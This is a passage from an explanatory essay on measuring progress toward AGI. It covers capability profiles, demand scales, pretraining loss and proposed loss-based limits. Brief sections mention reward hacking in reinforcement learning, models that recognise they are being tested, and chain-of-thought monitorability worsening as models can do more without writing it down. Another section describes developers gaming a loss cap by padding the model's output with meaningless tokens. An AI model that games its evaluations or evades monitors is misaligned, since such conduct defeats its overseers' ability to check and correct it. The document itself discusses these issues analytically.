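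The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to current models. For example, the reasoning domain covers the kind of abstraction that ARC-AGI tests, and OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 54.2% with GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Models have since done far better on ARC's puzzles and games. But GPT-5 had 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, so a perfect reasoning score would have raised its total only to 60%. Of the 43 points it was missing, 22 were in the three memory domains.

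### Ten faculties and a human sample

The framework that Burnell and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind in March 2026 uses an actual human sample. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The protocol has three stages:

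1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

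Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

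Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would meet it. More people meet it than that because human abilities are related. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about 1 person in 11 would meet it. A machine that fell below the median on one faculty would therefore be like most people, who have at least one such weakness. The weakness might still matter more in a machine, particularly if it were far below the median.

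This design deals with several faults of earlier human baselines, but the paper applies it only to hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a simpler profile with no test scores. Experts rate AI from level 1 to level 5 on nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence (OECD, 2025). According to the OECD, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD finalised its first ratings in November 2024, so they are of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

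### Grading tasks by what they demand

Instead of comparing a system with other test-takers, researchers can grade the tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this with demand scales, one for each ability. Hernández-Orallo is among them, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, as Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports. The method, ADeLe, works as follows:

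1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five are fields of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample questions per level.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question with each rubric and assigns a level. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings.
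3. The AI system under test answers the questions. To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate at each level of that demand.
5. The system's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.
6. To predict success on a new question, they have GPT-4o rate its demands and give the ratings to a statistical model trained on that system's earlier results.

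In one classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might require level 4 ability in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. If a system fails, the likely reason is that it is weak at understanding other minds.

A simple form of the curve is p = σ(k · (A − d)), where p is the chance of success, A is the ability, d is the demand level and k is the steepness. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1.2, its chance of success would be 83% at level 3, 59% at level 4 and 30% at level 5.

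Llama's average accuracy on the 3,785 questions behind that estimate was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would lower that to below 40%. Its estimated ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Testing more models wouldn't change the estimate either. In this respect, demand scales are better than an index such as Epoch's, whose estimates depend on the other models and benchmarks in the data.

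Estimates of high abilities are less reliable. Few questions were at level 5, the highest level on the rubrics, yet some abilities came out above 5. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. This is a reasonable way to make the curve eventually fall, but an estimate of 6 depends on that assumption much more than an estimate of 3 does.

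The ratings are fairly reliable. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with their consensus at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. The five had agreed with each other at 0.83 before discussing their ratings. But they all worked on the project, so we don't know whether outsiders would interpret the rubrics the same way.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, and at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though the result about other minds is based on only about 300 questions. The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. A Chinese civil service exam that supposedly tests logical reasoning also requires a lot of knowledge, so a low score doesn't show which of the two a model lacks. When the ADeLe Team compared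 what 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what their questions required, nine scored 0% for validity.

### How well the demands predict success

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. The first used only the demand ratings and how hard the answer was to guess. The second was a language model they trained further on the text of the questions, and the third used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The scores below show how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the tested model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5.

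| What is new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The demand ratings' advantage is greatest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. On those benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model. Once the ratings exist, training this predictor for one AI system takes about 4 seconds on a laptop chip, whereas training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

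The advantage was much smaller for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings scored 0.71 for o1 and the trained language model scored 0.70, although the demand ratings still gave more realistic probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. That seems likely, since a predictor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. The shortage also means that the original questions are too easy for models from 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

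The statistical model behind these predictions learns directly from the ratings and the system's past results, without using the 18 ability scores. Its accuracy is good evidence that the rubrics capture much of what makes questions hard for AI, but weaker evidence that each ability score measures something distinct. Predictions using only six of the demands were similarly accurate. The ratings still have practical uses. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses them to choose small sets of questions, so that testing a model takes less computing power.

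### People in the demand scales

The levels of a demand scale are partly defined by what people can do, although a model's ability on the scale does not depend on any human test score. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues put a question at level l if about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer it, which is one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

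The researchers based the rule on education statistics and their own judgment, without testing 10,000 people on the 16,108 questions, and wrote the rubrics to fit it. The unit therefore still depends on people, much as it does in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which explicitly ties levels to proportions of a population. One demand is even closer to METR's time horizon, because its level rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

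Zhou and colleagues suggest a second set of rubrics to extend the scales from level 5 to level 10 and beyond, but the rule stops working at the highest levels. At level 10, one person in a billion could answer, or about eight people alive today. At level 11, fewer than one person could. A scale for problems that nobody has solved would need another definition of difficulty.

Difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Few people know the details of an obscure treaty, but a language model may have read about it many times. As the levels rose, models' success rates fell steeply for some demands but much more gradually for knowledge of social science. This suggests that the rarity of an ability among people is not a good guide to difficulty for models in every field. The method shows this mismatch, but an ordinary comparison of average scores would not.

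Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to form a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By their own rule, a thousand times fewer people could answer a level-6 question than a level-3 one, so calling it "twice" as demanding is a convention. The levels are probably reliable enough to show that one logic problem is more demanding than another, but it's much less clear that level 4 in logic and level 4 in chemistry are equally hard for a machine.

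### Merging a profile

Anyone who wants a single figure for progress toward AGI has to merge the profile again. The simplest way is the arithmetic mean, which adds up n scores and divides by n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root, so it penalises low scores more. The minimum ignores everything except the weakest ability. Here are two systems with equal averages, scored out of 100:

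| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 80 |
| Planning | 60 | 60 |
| Memory | 70 | 10 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **60** | **60** |
| **Geometric mean** | **60** | **46** |
| **Minimum** | **50** | **10** |

The best method depends on how work combines the abilities. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of completing a step that requires that ability. If every job has one step and the four kinds of step are equally common, both systems complete 60% of jobs. If every job has four steps, one of each kind, and the chances are independent, A completes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 13%, while B completes about 4%. The arithmetic mean suits the first kind of work, and the geometric mean ranks systems correctly for the second because it is calculated from the same product. Real work is a mixture, and some jobs need excellent mathematics and hardly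 any memory, so B would be the better choice for them.

The harsher methods, the geometric mean and the minimum, can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so either method gives both models a 0, even though GPT-4 has 27 points and GPT-5 has 57. The minimum also depends on how finely a tester divides the abilities. Averaging language and memory into one ability would raise B's minimum from 10 to 50 without any change in B.

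Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the scores but warn that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the profile with it. The advice is sensible, although most people will remember the total. A single number is better justified when it measures something specific, such as how many of a company's jobs a system could complete, because the jobs then determine how to combine the scores.

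### Disputed weights

Equal weights are arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to emphasise breadth and largely concede this, saying that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the overall score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Burnell and colleagues have one memory faculty where Hendrycks and colleagues have three domains, because the human distinction between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines. If we average the three memory domains and count them as one, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 65%, while GPT-4's rises only from 27% to 29%.

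Speed is another disputed item. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to measure it separately. Zhou and colleagues consider processing speed and working memory uninformative about AI systems. Those two abilities together make up a fifth of the AGI score.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A profile can therefore show clear progress even when people disagree about which abilities matter most. The weights affect the result when each of two systems is better at something, or when someone asks how far a system is from 100%. GPT-5 would score 100% if all the weight were on mathematics and 0% if it were all on memory storage.

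### Human faculties in machines

A more basic objection is that the faculties found in people may not be the right categories for a machine's abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how scores vary together among people. Abilities that vary together in people could vary separately in machines with a different design and training, or the reverse. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their list. They mention that some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and that language models take in text directly instead of seeing or hearing it.

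Using machines' own scores to decide how to divide abilities isn't a simple alternative. Factor analyses of AI models have found one to three factors, and the ADeLe Team points out that an ability which every model has, or every model lacks, cannot appear as a factor. Long-term memory storage would not have appeared as a factor in a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both scored 0, but a list drawn up in advance can include it.

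Such a list can be useful without describing how a machine works inside. A doctor can use a checklist to find out that a patient can't hear, even if the checklist doesn't match the causes of disease. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then test which ones predict a model's results. This argument is good for the abilities on the list, but such tests can't show how important an ability is if no task in the data requires it. Zhou and colleagues' first set of questions was text-only and included little social interaction, so accurate predictions on it don't show how important vision is.

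A list can also miss an ability that people notice but haven't named. *A bad definition of AGI* describes a language model that made a requested change and, when asked afterward, said it was a bad idea. A good hairdresser would have spoken up before cutting. The missing ability could be called judgment or metacognition. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not list it as a domain. Adding a domain each time someone notices a new failure would improve the profile, but new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones.

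### Tools and what a profile describes

Tools make it unclear whether a profile describes the abilities of the model or of its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call using a strength to cover a weakness a "capability contortion". A model that can't retain new information can reread a very long record of its work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They argue that these methods hide the weakness but don't remove it. Rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, and search doesn't give a model a lasting memory of its own interactions.

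Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system but acknowledge that tools complicate individual tests. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't measure memory.

Tools can change a score greatly, as OpenAI's memory system did when it raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The scores with and without the memory system are both valid because they describe different systems. Testers could publish one profile with tools and one without, and list the tools used. An employer would mostly need the profile with tools, while a researcher studying what the model itself lacks would need the one without.

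## How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how poorly, on average, a pretrained model predicts each next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. Developers measure it before post-training and without tools. Unlike the scores in a capability profile, it doesn't depend on which abilities somebody chooses to test or which tools a model uses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Developers rarely publish their figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026, and they disagreed about how far anyone should rely on them.

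### Surprise, perplexity and compression

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model reads "Ice melts in spring" as four tokens, and gives each one the following probability after seeing the ones before it:

| Token | Probability | Surprise (−log₂ of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| melts | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| in | 1/2 | 1 bit |
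| spring | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The total surprise is 8 bits, so the loss is 8/4 = 2 bits per token. In general, for a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity converts this average back into a number of options. Here it is 2² = 4. As the software vendor ZeroEntropy explains, this means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a guess among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which would make the loss 1.39 but leave the perplexity at 4. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

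The 8 bits are also the space the sentence would take up in a compressed file. A method called arithmetic coding turns a text into a number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "Ice" gets a stretch 1/16 long. The sender then divides that stretch among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. After four tokens the remaining stretch is 1/16 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/256 long, and picking out a point inside it takes about eight binary digits. A receiver with the same model can make the same divisions and recover the sentence. Without a model, a fixed code for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would need 16 bits per token, or 64 in all.

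Conversely, every compressor is also a predictor, because a program that stores a text in L bits has in effect given it a probability of 2^(−L). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore describes modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

### Different tokens and different texts

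Another model might split the same sentence into eight shorter tokens. If its total surprise is also 8 bits, it predicts the sentence as well as the first model. But its loss is 1 bit per token instead of 2, and its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) gives this as one reason why losses from different developers can't be compared.

Dividing by the length of the original text removes the difference. "Ice melts in spring" is 19 bytes long, counting each letter and space as one byte, so both models score 8/19, or about 0.42 bits per byte.

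Measuring loss per token can also distort comparisons between one company's models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for the larger vocabulary it adopted with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted text just as well would have a loss of 0.91/0.95 ≈ 0.96 and would appear worse. Without a correction, OpenAI's figures would therefore understate its progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

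Bits per byte can't correct for differences between the texts themselves. Code is more repetitive than poetry, so the same model will have a lower loss on code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company measured its own models in its own way, so these figures don't show that Claude predicts three times better. Even the first Claude model, from March 2023, had a lower loss (0.313) than GPT-6.2 Astra.

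Testing every model on the same text would solve most of these problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create such a text fairly easily. Developers would have to keep it out of their training data, and someone would have to decide how much of it should be code, but that is much easier than agreeing on a list of human abilities.

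### Compression as a measure of intelligence

In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who was also working on universal intelligence, set up a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, based on the older idea that compression measures intelligence. He reasoned that a program can't make the text much smaller without exploiting grammar, facts and some of the connections between them. The smallest possible size is the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Entrants now have to compress one billion bytes, and the size of the decompression program counts toward the total compressed size. By 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of the original text.

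In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used large language models as compressors. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for pictures and sound, reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. This is evidence that skill at prediction can carry over to very different kinds of data. However, Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 billion bytes at two bytes each. Hutter's prize counts the model's size, so an entry using Chinchilla would be far larger than the billion bytes it was meant to compress. Pretraining loss does not count the model's size, so a developer gets credit for better prediction however large the model is.

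Loss also used to be a good guide to test results. Among about 30 public language models available by 2024, average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95. Earlier, Meta's OPT models of different sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, performed about equally well on multiple-choice tasks when they had the same perplexity. But both groups of models had little or none of the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason at length.

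Another reason developers liked loss is that benchmark questions leak into training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the team behind that model moved away from public benchmarks and relied on text it had deliberately excluded from training, particularly OpenAI's own code. A model can't have memorised text that wasn't in its training data, although that data may have included something similar.

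### OpenAI's published losses

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November 2026, gives the losses of OpenAI's models on this kind of private code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the newest model could compress the same code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

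Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's best unreleased model, which has a loss of 0.732 according to 机器之心.

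Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which is 0.061 above the top of that range. At the 2026 rate of improvement, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months, but at the earlier rate it would take nearly three years.

Some critics doubt the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is a product of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of private code to test on. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Another objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at much else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of models that anyone can download on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other texts, and the results agreed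 closely. That makes the code objection less worrying, though OpenAI could have shifted its training toward code more sharply than the developers of those models did.

It's harder to tell from a model's loss what it can do. The essay ties mathematical breakthroughs to a loss of 0.76, but only after they had happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 was made in advance, but "transformative" is so vague that almost any impressive result could be said to confirm it.

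Pachocki also acknowledges four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues list. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from the kind of test a developer could use to decide what to do, and leave out improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either.

### Where loss and capability part

The third of those weaknesses is probably the most serious for measuring progress. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with figures that show its size, setting OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. 机器之心 reports these:

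| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on the article, gives the same index scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predict text equally well, each with a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

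Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning models appeared during those years. Someone who followed only the loss would have concluded that the company was making almost no progress. In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall several times faster, but Epoch's index did not speed up nearly as much.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27.4 points, so the index did not rise by a fixed amount per unit of loss. Part of this mismatch is unsurprising, because the index's unit is a convention and equal drops in loss need not match equal gains on the index.

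Loss can part from accuracy even without any post-training. It depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer, whereas accuracy depends only on whether the right answer comes first. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Probability of the right answer when correct | 0.6 | 0.9 |
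| Probability of the right answer when wrong | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Loss (natural logarithms) | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Model B has a much lower loss because it is confident when it is right, yet it gets twice as many questions wrong. In a January 2026 preprint on perplexity as a guide to model quality, researchers at Google DeepMind argued formally that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. In practice, perplexity and accuracy usually improve together, as the results from public models suggest, so this is a better reason to distrust small differences in loss than to stop using loss.

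Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress the loss misses. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov computed the loss of each model's pretrained version on texts written after all the models' training data ended, adjusted for their different tokens, and fitted this formula:

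Epoch index = a − b · loss + c · release date in years

The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores. The yearly gain among models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models predict text equally well and one came out a year later, the later one should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress did not show up in the loss.

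That half includes everything that changed over time apart from prediction. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but developers may also have trained their models on the answers of stronger ones, or tuned them to the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov isn't sure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models. At OpenAI, the share not explained by prediction would have been much more than half between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and was probably less in 2026.

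### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants to use loss to limit AI development as well as to track it. The essay proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches some concrete milestone. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

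Loss has advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before the reinforcement learning that may make a model dangerous, and a low value may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Loss also saturates more slowly than a benchmark. Some American state laws instead identify advanced models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable in the world. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms now account for most of the improvement. He considers loss a much better guide to ability than computation, so his objections to loss apply even more strongly to the computation thresholds already in those laws.

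His first of three objections is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming that gains at a fixed loss continued at the same rate. Those gains could speed up, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, or slow down, if a weak pretrained model limits what later training can achieve. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person.

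Kaplan's second objection is that a developer under a cap could make its model's loss look worse while barely affecting the model's usefulness. Companies normally have an incentive to exaggerate their models' performance, but a cap gives them an incentive to understate it. A model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that, but other methods are less obvious. For example, a developer could train a model to put 10% of its probability on meaningless tokens at every step, then add a filter that removes them. Every real token's probability would fall to 0.9 times what it was, adding −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, erasing nearly three quarters of the improvement since GPT-4o, and users would notice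 no difference.

An auditor who knew about the filter could undo this trick. It's much harder to decide what counts as cheating when a change has an ordinary purpose. Kaplan mentions changing how training winds down, adding other training goals, or using methods that don't predict the next token at all. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses nothing by letting it rise. But to make a finished model score worse on a capability index, the company would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

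The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better. The misconduct score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan admits the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain its lower score.

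Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning the models write down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that models with a lower pretraining loss can reliably do more without writing anything down. Better pretraining may therefore improve a model's behaviour while making bad behaviour harder to spot. Kaplan agrees that this is a risk but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither company has published enough to show which effect is larger.

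Under a cap on loss, developers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that if the cap were later lifted, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the cap. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay would provide more time and an imperfect standard can be amended, but they would prefer to limit research on training methods as well.

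Kaplan instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems sensible, since loss and capability indices fail in different ways. But it brings back the problems of choosing benchmarks, which using a single loss figure was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting people and going beyond them

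People have no part in the unit of this measure, which is a bit, or in its target, since a lower loss is better whether or not any person could achieve it. They are its source, because they wrote the text. (If AI models wrote some of OpenAI's private code, they are part of the source as well, and later models might find their work unusually easy to predict.)

A model that learns to predict human writing can become more capable than the writers, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose an author multiplies two prime numbers of 100 digits each and writes down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the first prime from the product, a model would have to factor a 200-digit number, which takes an enormous amount of computation by any publicly known method. A model that can't do this will have a loss of more than 300 bits on that prime, and one that can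 will have almost none. Loss can therefore keep falling after a model passes human ability. In a 2022 Redwood Research study, people did worse than even small language models at guessing the next token of ordinary web text.

But such passages are rare. If a test text of a billion tokens contained 100 of these factorisations, a model that learned to solve them all would lower its loss by only about 0.00003 bits per token. Learning the company's preferred way of naming variables could easily lower it more. Loss counts every bit of surprise equally, and most of those bits have nothing to do with the abilities people care about. A model can also lower its loss by predicting mistakes. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 = 54, a model that predicts 56 gets a worse score than one that predicts 54. Post-training can bring out a model's knowledge of the right answer, but then the evidence that the model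 goes beyond its authors comes from what it does afterwards, as with the mathematical results, and not from the loss.

Then there is the floor. Some surprise is unavoidable, because a programmer might reasonably call a variable "total" or "sum" and nothing in the earlier text determines which. The loss that a model could still get rid of is the measured loss minus this unavoidable part, whose size nobody knows. The same fall in OpenAI's figures, from 0.91 to 0.76, could therefore mean very different things:

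| If the floor is | Avoidable loss at 0.91 | Avoidable loss at 0.76 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |

Researchers can estimate a floor by training models of increasing size on increasing amounts of text and extending the curve. DeepMind did this for the Chinchilla project in 2022 and got 1.69 per token, in natural logarithms, for the text it used. Epoch AI re-analysed the same experiments two years later and got 1.82. The 0.13 difference is nearly as large as the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, although that improvement was measured on different text. If the floor for OpenAI's code is as high as 0.70, no model will reach the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities.

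## Judging a system by its internal mechanisms

Pretraining loss, like a benchmark score, depends only on a model's output. Two models that make identical predictions have the same loss, even if one works out its predictions and the other has memorised them. Some philosophers and AI researchers consider that difference essential and would judge progress toward AGI partly by a system's mechanism, the internal process that produces its behaviour.

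### A machine that looks up its replies

The classic argument for judging a system by its internal mechanisms comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing Test whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar objection to the Turing Test in 1956.

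The argument has four steps:

1. Two systems could respond equally well in every possible situation and still work differently inside.
2. One of them could be intelligent and the other, like the lookup machine, not.
3. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its internal process.
4. So no test of behaviour alone can establish that a system is intelligent.

Block supports the second step with the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who found this out would stop calling Jones a genius, although the moves would be the same.

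Judging a system by its internal mechanisms doesn't mean requiring it to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information quite differently from us, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Block's argument excludes only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies. Block doesn't say much about what an intelligent process needs, beyond a "richness" that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. The argument can therefore show that a good score is misleading, but it can't rank two systems that both do more than look things up.

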